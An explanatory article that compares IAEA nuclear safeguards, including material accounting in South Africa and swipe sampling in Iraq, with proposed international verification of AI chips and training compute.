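# Physical traces and verified absence: nuclear material and AI compute compared

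## What it takes to certify that nothing is hidden

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors can confirm that declared material is present much more easily than they can establish that nothing is hidden. If a state declares forty fuel assemblies (bundles of uranium rods) in a storage pond, an inspector can verify this in one visit by counting them and measuring some. To rule out a forty-first assembly elsewhere, inspectors would have to account for every building, tunnel and warehouse in the country.

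Researchers who work on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) face the same imbalance. Several have proposed international agreements on the computing hardware behind the most capable AI systems. Inspectors would have to confirm both that a state has the processors it reports and that it has no others. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes confirm the second point, partly because nuclear material leaves physical traces. It is much less clear whether AI hardware leaves comparable traces.

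Finding nothing is good evidence of absence only when the search would probably have found what was there. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings, one of which may hold a secret plant. Inspectors visit 50 of them at random, and in the right building they would notice the plant nine times out of ten. If the plant exists, their chance of finding it is 50/1,000 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Let D be that chance and p the probability that an observer gave to the plant's existence before the search. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is p(1 − D)/(1 − pD). If p was 20%, it falls only to about 19%. A search with D at 90% would have lowered it to about 2%.

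How large D has to be is partly a political question. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

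### Safeguards, declarations and the Additional Protocol

Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and analysis behind the IAEA's findings. The IAEA describes them as technical measures for independently verifying that a state keeps its legal commitment not to divert nuclear material to weapons. States accept them by agreement. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country, and 182 of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024 had one in force.

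Verification starts with a declaration. Operators count and measure the nuclear material they hold, and the IAEA receives an itemised list for each facility. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the list as covering the type of material (plutonium, low-enriched uranium, spent fuel), its quantity, location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), and any change since the last report. Inspectors check the list on site, and analysts use it in the material balance, which compares the amount that should be present according to the records with the amount measured.

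The Agency uses seals and cameras to monitor declared material between visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, both of which can provide evidence about things a state has not declared.

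A comprehensive agreement alone gives inspectors limited means of looking for undeclared activities. The Additional Protocol, which a state may also conclude, gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. By the end of June 2025 the IAEA counted 138 states with both agreements in force. Only these states are eligible for what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), which covers states without nuclear weapons (NNWS) under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), this conclusion means that the Agency has found no indication of diverted declared material, misused declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities. The Agency searches and weighs the results before concluding this, but finding no indication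 falls short of proof.

The IAEA does not reach this conclusion easily. In a statement on the agency's report for 2025, the European Union noted that 75 states had received it, while the evaluation was still under way for 63 others with both agreements in force. An unfinished evaluation is not an accusation, but it means that in almost half of the states that have granted the wider access, the IAEA could vouch for the declared material but not yet for the absence of anything else. The number of states that have received the conclusion has also barely changed, from 74 at the end of 2022 to 75 in 2024, the year Morocco joined the group. The finding is also not permanent. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported that the United Arab Emirates had obtained it for the fourth year.

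All of this depends on access. In Iran, where inspectors have had almost none since mid-2025, the Agency could draw no conclusion for that year even about previously declared material, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western governments.

### AI chips and what a state might declare

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end, data-centre-grade chips. A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers with their power supply, cooling and network. Developers need data centres mainly for training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data, because training a leading model can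 take thousands of chips working together as one cluster. Running the finished model for users also takes chips, often the same ones.

A convenient unit for this work is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. A cluster of 10,000 chips that trains a model for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. In theory, 1,000 chips could supply the same number in 300 days. An agreement could therefore limit the chips, the work they do, or both, and that choice would determine what a state had to declare.

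The proposals differ accordingly. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, as well as reports from cloud companies and developers on the computing power they use for training. Krawec sketches a confidential inventory of each data centre's chips, host processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that a verification system could track the total number of chips in use, their energy consumption and their location. It also describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. In Daley's narrower test case, the United States and China declare in advance every training run above an agreed amount of computation.

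*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes two ways to prevent large-scale training. The parties can make sure that nobody has the hardware, or that nobody uses it for such training. Stock verification checks how many AI chips exist and where they are, while flow verification checks which computations they have carried out. Undeclared compute can be either a warehouse of chips missing from the inventory or a forbidden training run on chips that the inventory lists.

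Verifying the data flows of a known cluster does not show whether another cluster is hidden in a warehouse. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspecting party record a digital fingerprint of all data traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared computations account for that traffic. If the method works, it covers all of a known cluster. The paper expressly does not address how to prevent undeclared hardware, and inspectors cannot record the traffic of a cluster they do not know about.

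No state is bound by an agreement of this kind, so the AI side of the comparison concerns only proposals. Ansari's April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, placed the international schemes at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. In August, Daley still treated a deal between the United States and China as hypothetical.

### Chips are not radioactive

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually begin with the similarities, to which Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix. Turning uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material is a long and expensive process that states can monitor, and so is using chips to produce a trained model. An AI chip corresponds roughly to a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The chip supply chain looks easier to monitor in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on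 a single company, while the various dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues write in the same appendix that chips are harder than nuclear material to detect at ports and other border crossings because they are not radioactive. They add that many methods of tracking nuclear material, including international inspections, rely on matching radioactive emissions to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, and that these methods do not carry over to computing hardware. Ansari repeats the point two years later, after reviewing 20 hardware mechanisms that range from chip registries to remote off-switches. Customs officers can screen for nuclear material with a roadside radiation detector, but no comparable detector exists for AI chips.

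Krawec's study lists 24 of the IAEA's tools and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The text singles out three and rates how feasible each is at present: open-source collection (highly), voluntary reporting (moderately) and hardware inventories (barely). All three rely on information that somebody has published or reported. Hardware inventories rate lowest because no central body has the power to demand them.

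Only the open-source tool could readily point to something that its owner wants to conceal. The IAEA's version gathers news reports, scientific articles, social media posts and other public material by keyword, updates the collection twice a day and relies on analysts to remove errors. An AI version could add patents and shipping records for computing hardware, and it would need no state's permission. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. This is tolerable for spotting a suspicious project, since one good lead is enough, but it is a much more serious weakness for anyone who wants to conclude that there was no project because the search found nothing.

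### Five tests for a marker

The missing piece is a physical marker, which here means any physical feature or trace from which an inspector can infer that a restricted item or activity is or was present. Ansari does propose monitoring electrical power as a counterpart to environmental sampling, the IAEA's practice of collecting dust and other material to look for traces of nuclear work. Whether the two are alike depends on which properties of dust matter to an inspector. No treaty lists these properties, so the five tests below were made for this comparison and are illustrated with plutonium dust.

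1. *Does the activity leave the marker whether or not the operator cooperates?* A state with something to hide will not help inspectors to find it. Work with plutonium sheds microscopic particles that nobody at the plant chose to release and that cleaning seldom removes completely.

2. *Does the marker last after the activity ends?* Inspectors often arrive late, sometimes by years. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so decades make almost no difference to a particle of it.

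3. *Does it spread to the surroundings?* If it does, inspectors need not find the exact room. Particles travel on shoes, clothing and moving air, and a cotton cloth wiped along a nearby corridor may pick some up.

4. *Is it specific to what the agreement restricts?* A marker that lawful activity also produces will raise alarms everywhere. Plutonium is almost absent from nature, and the proportions of its isotopes help a laboratory to tell a plant's product from the fallout of old bomb tests.

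5. *Can an outsider read it without an earlier record of the same object?* Nobody has a file on an object that has never been declared. A laboratory can identify plutonium by its atomic mass and its radiation even if no inspector has ever taken a sample from that plant before.

The third test affects the arithmetic of searching most directly. Suppose that in the invented country of 1,000 buildings a trace spreads far enough for each visit to cover 20 buildings, with the same nine-in-ten chance of noticing it. Fifty well-spaced visits then cover the whole country, and the chance of detection rises from 4.5% to 90%. Real dust does not spread this neatly, and real inspectors do not choose buildings at random, but persistence and spread both raise the chance of detection.

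A marker can fail some of these tests and still be valuable. A serial number means little to an inspector without a register to look it up in, but with one it is an excellent way to confirm that a declared chip is where it should be. An outsider can measure a data centre's power consumption without any earlier record of the chips inside, but the signal ends when the machines stop, and an inspector who comes a month later cannot measure it. Power consumption, which Ansari treats as the counterpart to environmental sampling, is therefore a poor match for it on at least the second test.

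Daley doubts that anyone should demand proof that nothing is hidden. "We will not prove the negative," he writes of AI, and he would settle for catching serious cheating early enough to respond. The objection has force, since the IAEA itself certifies only that it found no indication of anything hidden. But even catching serious cheating in time requires a search that would probably find it if it were there. Inspectors can do this by looking for physical traces. For nuclear material, they can also check a country's accounts, because uranium does not vanish and whatever the country has mined, bought and enriched must still be accounted for.

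## South Africa: balancing a country's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and then took them apart. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the state president ordered the destruction of the six devices and an unfinished seventh in February 1990. By 6 September 1991 the weapons makers had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that had enriched it. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, and on 30 October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material.

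The inventory listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU). South Africa did not explain why it had made the material, and Kelley (2023), one of the inspectors, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it had no obligation to. The IAEA's member states asked the Agency to verify that the inventory was complete. The inspectors therefore had to establish that South Africa, which had enriched uranium without supervision since the 1970s, had kept none of it back. The core of one South African bomb weighed about 55 kg. Uranium metal is so dense that this amount fills only about three litres, and no search of buildings could have ruled out a hidden stock that small. The inspectors instead calculated how much HEU the country could have made and compared the result with what it had declared.

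### Why uranium can be balanced

Between the mine and the bomb, uranium passes through several chemical forms, including an oxide, a gas (uranium hexafluoride) and a metal. Chemical reactions do not change an atom's nucleus, so every uranium atom that enters a chemical plant ends up in the product, in the waste or stuck in the equipment. Radioactive decay makes no practical difference, since uranium-235, the isotope that matters for bombs, has a half-life of about 700 million years.

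Reactors destroy uranium by splitting it, but the energy they produce shows roughly how much. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) makes this calculation for SAFARI-1, a research reactor near Pretoria. While it ran on South African fuel enriched to 45%, it produced about 12,500 megawatt-days of heat. At 1.25 grams of uranium-235 per megawatt-day, the reactor used up almost 16 kg.

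Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a leftover with a lower share, called depleted uranium or tails. The plant creates no uranium-235, so inspectors can draw up one balance for all the uranium and another for uranium-235 alone.

Rarity also helps. HEU (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235) does not occur in nature, and plutonium barely does, so a state that has kilograms of either must have made or imported them. Making HEU requires an enrichment plant, while plutonium requires a reactor to produce it and a reprocessing plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Inspectors therefore have only a few kinds of plant to audit. In South Africa, the Pilot Enrichment Plant beside the Pelindaba research centre produced all the HEU.

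### Material unaccounted for

Accountants of nuclear material draw up a balance for a defined area, such as one plant, over a defined period. The result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should then hold 90 kg. If the operator measures 88 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. The missing 2 kg may be inside pipes or in waste that nobody measured, somebody may have taken it, or the scales may have been slightly wrong. (The same equation works for AI chips, with production as an addition and scrapping as a removal.)

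Albright's estimates for the South African weapons programme give a real balance of this kind. The programme received about 478 kg of HEU. About 385 kg went into seven bomb cores, 88 kg became scrap that the AEC recycled, and roughly 6 kg was lost. These add up to 479 kg, which matches the amount received to within rounding.

Each of the four terms in the formula has a measurement error, and these errors combine into the error of the MUF. If they are independent, the square of the combined error is the sum of their squares. A MUF of 2 kg is weak evidence that material is missing if the combined error is 5 kg, and a MUF of zero does not rule out theft, because an error in the opposite direction could hide a theft of 5 kg.

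The IAEA judges whether an error is tolerable by comparing it with a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which a first bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. South Africa's weapons had a simple design that fired one piece of uranium into another, and each used nearly twice that amount of uranium-235.

### Fifteen years of paper

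Balancing past production requires records from that period. A comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges a state to keep its records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) calls their survival fortunate. The AEC first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. The team thought these were insufficient, and the AEC then added the accounting records of both its enrichment plants, along with data on the flows of all imported and domestic uranium and on the pilot plant's electricity consumption.

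The plant's production was irregular. Stumpf, who headed the AEC, dates full operation to March 1977 and the first withdrawal of HEU to January 1978 (Stumpf 1995). In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted violently with the hydrogen that carried it, and the plant produced no more HEU until July 1981. In the second half of 1986 it made low-enriched fuel for a power station instead, and it closed in February 1990. The inspectors checked a random selection of records for consistency and closely studied the periods when production changed.

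One of the inspectors recalls the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with former inspectors produced by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The team reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take samples. Agencies in several countries, including the FBI, tested the ink and paper, and all of them confirmed the dates. The inspector had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the individual operators who filled them in.

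To hide an undeclared production run, a forger would have had to account for the electricity used to separate the isotopes, the feed consumed and the number of stages running. The IAEA compared the electricity data with the plant's operating settings, the availability of its stages and the registers of feed and product. It found them consistent with each other and with the declared production. The electricity data began only in 1980, so this part of the check did not cover the HEU produced in 1978 and 1979, which went into the first bomb.

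### The discrepancy in the tails

In 1992 the team found that the uranium-235 accounts did not balance at either enrichment plant. The IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" without giving their size. It suspected errors in the measurements of depleted uranium, for which the pilot plant had never had a formal quality-control programme. According to the AEC, the managers had put little financial value on the material.

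Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, sets out the arithmetic. Let F be the mass of the feed, H that of the HEU, L that of the low-enriched product and T that of the tails, and let x stand for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then:

F = H + L + T

x(F)·F = x(H)·H + x(L)·L + x(T)·T

With three of the four streams measured, the equations give the amount of uranium-235 that should be in the HEU. The difficulty is that more of the uranium-235 ends up in the tails than in the HEU. The pilot plant's tails contained 0.456% uranium-235 on average, so the plant needed about 351 kg of natural uranium to make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and it left 350 kg of tails. The product contained 0.9 kg of uranium-235 and the tails 1.6 kg.

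The AEC had measured its HEU precisely, but it had neither weighed nor sampled the tails accurately. The tails filled some 600 cylinders, typically in five or six layers, and their uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years. The AEC put the error in the average content at 0.071 percentage points, or 15.6% of the value. Cochran gives the total mass of tails as 370,643 kg, and 0.071% of that is about 263 kg of uranium-235. Statisticians usually double this error to give a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, which yields the 526 kg that the AEC published.

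This equals 21 significant quantities. The AEC added that the uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy, from which Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kg was missing. That gap is statistically unremarkable, at less than half of one standard error, but it is also about four significant quantities. On these figures, the balance could not distinguish a complete declaration from one that left out enough uranium for several bombs.

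South Africa maintained that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails and that better measurements would confirm this. Cochran pointed out that better measurements could equally well show that the tails contained less uranium-235 than the AEC had assumed, which would increase the discrepancy. In his view, only South Africa knew whether it had hidden any HEU.

### How the IAEA resolved it

Members of the team returned four times in the following year. They went through the pilot plant's records again, period by period, including the shutdowns, and questioned AEC officials about them. The IAEA reported in September 1993 that the clarifications had substantially reduced the discrepancy. Allowing for the normal uncertainty of such data, the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's enriched and depleted uranium matched the feed.

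The team also estimated how much HEU the plant could have produced. It examined many thousands of operating records, as well as technical reports on the plant's peculiarities, such as uranium reacting with the construction materials and reducing the output. The calculated capacity was consistent with the declared amount. This evidence was valuable because it relied much less on the poorly measured tails. To deceive the inspectors in both analyses, South Africa would have needed a consistent false account of 15 years of plant operation, including the shutdowns.

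Cochran's article appeared after this conclusion, but its error figures come from a talk Stumpf gave in July 1993, before the IAEA announced the reduction. They show how weak the balance was by itself, but they do not refute the later result. Because the IAEA published neither the original discrepancy nor the remaining one, outsiders cannot check how much of the doubt it removed. Outside estimates also differ widely. Cochran estimated that South Africa had about 662 kg of uranium-235 in HEU on hand. Albright's later estimate of somewhat more than 800 kg of HEU, at an average enrichment of about 70%, implies about 100 kg less uranium-235, a difference of about four significant quantities.

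On 24 March 1993, midway through the investigation, South Africa announced that it had once had nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's own account, the weapons makers had returned the HEU before the safeguards agreement took effect, and the 1991 inventory already included it. This contradicts the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), which attributes the Agency's favourable finding to previously unreported HEU from the weapons. After the announcement, the inspectors could also audit the transfers between the AEC and the arms manufacturer, and they concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had come back.

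The inspectors had begun to suspect a weapons programme from the quantities of uranium alone. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, says in the PNNL conversations that the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could account for. If South Africa had not confessed, the Agency would have had to raise the matter itself.

### What the balance did not cover

The accounts for other kinds of uranium were worse. South Africa had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices, because it considered them ordinary metal. The IAEA could say only that nothing suggested substantial amounts were missing. The discrepancy at the larger, semi-commercial plant was still unresolved in September 1993. The inspectors had given it lower priority because that plant made only low-enriched uranium.

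Waste took much longer to account for. Perricos remembers thousands of drums of contaminated filters, scrap and uranium deposits standing on a hill at Pelindaba. The inspectors needed to measure some of them to close the balance, and a properly random sample would have included the last drum in the last row. According to Kelley, they spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium figures, compared with about 30 on the weapons themselves, and did not finish characterising some of the HEU waste until 2012. The IAEA had already drawn its broader conclusion for South Africa in 2010. Albright reports that the measurements added a relatively small amount to the declared stock. South Africa had therefore declared slightly too little HEU in 1991, although nothing suggests that it did so on purpose.

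A balance also covers only the uranium that enters the accounts. South Africa produced uranium from its gold mines, and the full safeguards procedures do not apply to ore concentrate. The AEC withheld the shipping documents for some of its imports to protect the suppliers. If the AEC had fed unrecorded uranium into a secret second enrichment plant, the pilot plant's books would still have balanced. The inspectors' case against this possibility rested on their visits, the absence of contrary information, and the difficulty of hiding an enrichment plant.

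A 1992 visit shows how limited this kind of evidence can be. Acting on information it had received, the team went to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and found a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor, which South African officials described as a store and workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. The next year South Africa disclosed that engineers had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests at Vastrap in the 1970s. Stumpf later mentioned a corrugated iron shed built over one of the shafts in 1987, very probably the building the team had seen. The 1992 finding was correct, since nobody had tested a bomb there. But because no nuclear material had gone into the shafts, neither samples nor accounts could show what they were for.

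South Africa's cooperation partly made up for the incomplete measurements. The government invited inspectors to go anywhere connected with the former programme, and officials answered questions about entries more than ten years old. Perricos considers access the most important condition. If the government had not cooperated, the same measurements would have left the discrepancy unexplained.

### Tokai and THORP

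The pilot plant was small, and poor measurements were its main problem. In a large plant, even good measurements leave too much uncertainty. For example, a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The amount that could disappear unnoticed is larger still. If the inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they must disregard any shortfall below about 1.65 times the error, or 132 kg. A real loss has to be about twice as large, 263 kg, for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it. That is 33 significant quantities of plutonium, and it would still be more than three if the measurements were ten times more accurate.

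Japan's experience at Tokai shows how such uncertainties build up. In January 2003 the government disclosed that the reprocessing plant there had separated about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than it should have, roughly 3% of the total. Recalculation reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. Some of the plutonium had gone into liquid waste, and some had decayed, because the isotope plutonium-241 turns into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. The estimate of how much plutonium the fuel contained on arrival had also been too high. An operator weighs fresh uranium before use, but until the spent fuel is dissolved and sampled, the operator has to calculate how much plutonium the reactor created. There was no evidence of theft, but the remaining 59 kg still amounted to more than seven significant quantities.

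At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, plutonium really had gone missing from the process. A pipe broke, and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel, containing some 160 kg of plutonium, ran onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. The leak probably began in the summer of 2004, but staff did not find it until April 2005, when discrepancies in the material accounts led them to inspect the cell by camera. By then, 20 significant quantities of plutonium had been in the wrong place for months, long enough for a thief to have turned the material into weapons.

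### Seals, cameras and shorter periods

One remedy is to draw up the balance more often. If the plant that processes 8 tonnes a year does this every month, each balance covers about 667 kg, and a 1% error is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. An abrupt loss then shows up within weeks. But the operator has to estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the plant is running, because emptying it every month would lose too much production. South Africa's managers had refused to interrupt production to drain their equipment even for an annual inventory, which was one reason the IAEA disregarded the AEC's own MUF figures.

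Monthly balances are less effective against slow theft, where a thief takes a little each month. If the twelve errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error for the year is 6.7 kg multiplied by the square root of 12, or about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month. If all the errors are of this kind, they add up to the original 80 kg. The yearly error at a real plant lies somewhere between these two extremes.

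Seals and cameras make inspectors less dependent on measurement. Inspectors measure a container of plutonium once and seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can reuse the earlier figure without adding a new measurement error. Electronic seals also record when somebody opened them. Cameras cover the hatches, cranes and storage areas that material would have to pass through, and footage of an unexplained cask leaving a building is evidence no matter how inaccurate the scales are. A thief would have to evade the surveillance as well as keep the loss within the measurement error.

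This protection starts only when inspectors install the equipment. South Africa had refused to put its pilot plant under safeguards, so the IAEA had no seals or cameras there while the plant was making HEU. The inspectors who arrived in 1991 had to rely on paper records that the rules would have allowed the AEC to throw away.

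## Iraq and North Korea: what swipe samples reveal

In South Africa, the inspectors could work from the operators' records. A few months earlier in Iraq, they had faced bombed nuclear sites and a government that had dismantled, smashed and buried equipment to hide a uranium enrichment programme. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, they could not collect conventional samples at one destroyed facility, so they wiped objects with cotton towels. The dust on the towels contained uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched.

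Iraq openly owned highly enriched uranium as fuel for its research reactors, so traces of it were not incriminating in themselves. But the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) also mentions uranium that matched none of the declared material, including some so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. As far as anyone knew, no country still used that method. These results and further inspections led Iraq to disclose the programme in July 1991.

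Electromagnetic separation uses a machine called a calutron, which turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. The lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly and lands in one graphite pocket, while uranium-238 lands in another. The uranium-238 pocket catches very little uranium-235, so its contents can be far more depleted than the tails of a plant like South Africa's.

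*Dans les coulisses*, by the IAEA laboratory scientists Donohue and Zeisler, gives the results for calutron parts that inspectors brought back. Analysts scraped the graphite with a razor blade until they had about a gram of powder, then dissolved the uranium out of it with acid. Pieces from the end where uranium entered the machine contained 0.71% uranium-235, the natural share. Fragments of the collecting pockets ranged from 0.06% to 6.84%. Analysts could therefore still tell from the broken graphite what each part had done. The highest figure was well below the roughly 90% typical of weapons material.

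Other samples concerned the weapon itself. Iraqi documents showed that scientists had worked on neutron sources made of polonium-210 and beryllium, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. Inspectors swiped a glove box (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material) that had come from the Tuwaitha research centre and was buried in the desert. The swipe emitted alpha particles of 5.3 million electronvolts, as polonium-210 does, and a government laboratory confirmed the result.

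The IAEA's laboratories handled almost 900 samples from eight inspections in 1991, including swipes, soil, plants, rock and water. Donohue and Zeisler point out that the samples gave no firm sign of any further undeclared programme. This was some reassurance, but only about the places inspectors had sampled.

The Agency introduced environmental sampling as a regular inspection measure in 1996. Inspectors can use it under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and more widely where an Additional Protocol is in force.

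### From the cloth to the laboratory

Swipe sampling works because every process, however leak-tight, emits small amounts of material, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Soil, water and plants can also carry these traces, but inspectors usually collect them some distance from a facility, where the material is much more diluted. A cloth picks up dust inside the building and is easier to transport than a kilogram of soil or a litre of water. Inspectors can also take several swipes at the same spot.

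Each swipe is a 10 by 10 cm cotton square. Technicians pack 6 to 10 of them into a kit, with two pairs of gloves and a supply of bags, in a room with filtered air that staff enter through air showers. A stray particle from another plant could lead to a false accusation, so inspectors first wipe their own clothing to record what they are bringing in. They then work in pairs. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* describes one inspector handling the used swipes while the other touches only the clean equipment. Areas around ventilation systems are especially useful to swipe because dust collects there.

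At the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, staff replace the labels with codes that conceal the country and the site. Without opening the bags, they screen each swipe for gamma rays, which identify many radioactive isotopes, and use X-rays to detect uranium in amounts below a microgram. The results help staff handle the sample safely and choose the next analysis. At least two laboratories then examine the material. The IAEA mixes in clean and deliberately contaminated cloths to test whether the laboratories report correctly.

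For bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the entire swipe. They add a known amount of a rare isotope as a measuring standard, separate the uranium and plutonium, and put each into a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. If chemists add 10 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium-233 and the instrument counts five atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-233, the swipe held about 50 picograms of uranium-238. Bulk analysis takes three to four weeks per sample on average and is the best way to detect very small amounts.

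Bulk analysis of a swipe gives only an average. Suppose a swipe carries 100 nanograms of natural uranium and one particle, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, containing 5 picograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The particle raises the average share of uranium-235 from 0.711% to about 0.715%, an increase that an analyst could easily overlook.

Particle analysis of a swipe sample would reveal highly enriched uranium. Technicians vacuum the dust off the cloth and onto a small disc. In the most common technique, secondary ion mass spectrometry, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particles, and the instrument makes one image from the uranium-235 and another from the uranium-238. Comparing the two images gives the enrichment of each particle. One automated run can cover several thousand uranium particles, and the highly enriched ones stand out when analysts plot the results.

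An electron microscope can more quickly find particles that contain heavy elements. It also measures the proportions of uranium, plutonium and americium in each particle, but it cannot tell one isotope from another.

Particle analysis can also mislead. If the detector counts only 100 atoms of uranium-235, chance alone produces an error of about 10%. If two particles lie close together, the instrument may combine their signals and report a composition that neither of them has. *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles* (2025) presents an automated method meant to avoid this by measuring particles one by one in overnight runs. A workshop abstract, *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026), describes the established techniques as expensive and time-consuming.

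The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* gives the detection limit as less than a trillionth of a gram. By September 2021, inspectors had collected around 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. The yearly number rose from 473 in 2021, according to the IAEA, to 600 in 2023. The IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications in 2023, so inspectors took no environmental samples on at least four out of five visits.

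### What isotope ratios reveal

The amount of uranium or plutonium shows only that the material was there, but the ratios between its isotopes show what somebody did with it, because enrichment plants, reactors and time each change those ratios differently.

| Ratio | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 to uranium-238 | Enrichment. A value above the natural one indicates enriched product, and a value below it indicates tails. |
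| Uranium-236 to other uranium | Irradiation. Uranium-236 forms in reactors when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, and it is almost absent from nature. |
| Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | How long the fuel was irradiated. The share of plutonium-240 grows while fuel stays in a reactor. |
| Cerium-144 to caesium-137 | Time since the fuel left the reactor. Cerium-144 decays much faster. |
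| Americium-241 to plutonium-241 | Time since somebody last purified the plutonium. |

The ratio of cerium-144 to caesium-137 is useful in hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle spent fuel by remote control. Cerium-144 has a half-life of about 285 days and caesium-137 one of about 30 years, so five years after the fuel leaves the reactor, the ratio has dropped to little more than 1% of its starting value. If an operator says a hot cell has been idle for five years and a swipe shows a much higher ratio, somebody has probably handled fresher fuel there.

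Lützenkirchen (2010), in *How To Find the Needle in a Hay Stack*, compares the isotopic composition of the particles to a fingerprint of the plant or production process, and adds that analysts can study a particle's shape and chemistry. Analysts still have to compare the result with what the state has declared. A particle of 4% enriched uranium is normal in a reactor fuel factory but would need explaining in a country that has declared only natural uranium.

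### How long the traces last

A picogram of plutonium-239 contains about 2.5 billion atoms, and only about 2.2 million of them, less than 0.1%, decay in 30 years. Uranium-235 decays far more slowly.

Such small amounts of these long-lived materials are barely radioactive. In a picogram of plutonium, one atom decays about every seven minutes, and in a picogram of uranium-235, about one every five months. Laboratories therefore sort the atoms by mass instead of waiting for them to decay. This makes the absence of radioactivity in AI chips less of an obstacle to inspection than it first appears. Inspectors could do without radiation if making or using chips left some other residue that was equally distinctive and durable.

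Some nuclear traces decay faster. The inspectors found polonium-210 on the glove box because they came soon enough after the Iraqi work. Its half-life is 138 days, so only about 0.01% of it would have been left after five years.

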